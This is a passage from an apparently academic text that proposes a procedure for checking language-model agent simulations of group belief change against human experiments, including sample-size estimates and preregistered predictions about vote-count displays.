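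None of the studies in this section predicted how changing a governance rule would affect groups of people and then checked the prediction against data the researchers hadn't seen. The song experiments described earlier come closer, because people and agents were both tested with popularity hidden, visible and ranked, but Hashemi and colleagues already had the human results.

### A validation procedure

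**Match single steps.** The designer recruits people, records their starting beliefs, and shows them the same evidence and social signals that the agents will see. Half see the display used by one rule and half see the display used by the other. The designer then gives each agent its counterpart's starting belief and compares:

- how many people and agents keep their belief, and how far the others move;
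- how both respond as the visible majority grows, using the response curve described earlier;
- whether the agents predict people better than a rule that nobody changes their mind.

The last comparison is a useful minimum because many people don't change their beliefs. The test should also include people whose beliefs are like those agents hold late in a run, since a model that simulates belief change well from typical starting beliefs may do badly from others.

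Comparing a simulation with people can show that it is wrong, but this can't validate a simulation that runs for many rounds. To rule out a drift of more than 0.3 points over 30 rounds, the designer would have to measure the bias in each round to within 0.01 points. If errors vary as much as Pohl and colleagues' results imply, that would take roughly 43,000 answers, compared with the 1,173 they had.

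**Reproducing known group experiments** reveals errors that build up over several rounds. The partisan crowds and Music Lab experiments are good choices because each used many separate groups, so the designer can compare the variation between groups as well as the average. The agents should do the same task as the people, with new questions or songs where possible. The designer can use some of the experiments to adjust prompts and settings, but has to test the final version on others.

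The designer could predict the effect of a rule change before seeing the result in people. For the forum with the vote counts, the designer could give groups of 25 people private clues about an invented claim. Some groups would see a running count and others wouldn't. In half the groups of each kind, the clues would initially favour the false claim. With 20 groups in each of the four conditions, this takes 2,000 people. If final support for the true claim varies between groups with a standard deviation of 15 points, the experiment has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of the running count of about 13 points, either among groups whose clues initially favour the false claim or among the rest.

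Before anyone collects these data, the designer fixes the model version and prompts, runs the simulation, and publishes the predicted effect of the count, with a margin of error, for each starting majority. Predicting only which rule will win is too easy, since a random guess would be right half the time. Existing data can also be used if someone else withholds them until the predictions are public, and if they are too recent for the model to have been trained on them.

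The simulation's predictions should then be compared with ones that are easier to make: no effect, a pooled forecast from experts, and a simple equation fitted to the human response curves from the single-step test. If the equation predicts just as well, language-model agents are unnecessary for this question. If the agents do better, that supports using them to predict the effects of similar changes to vote counts, but a rule such as Credibility Governance, which also changes whose votes count, would need its own test with people.
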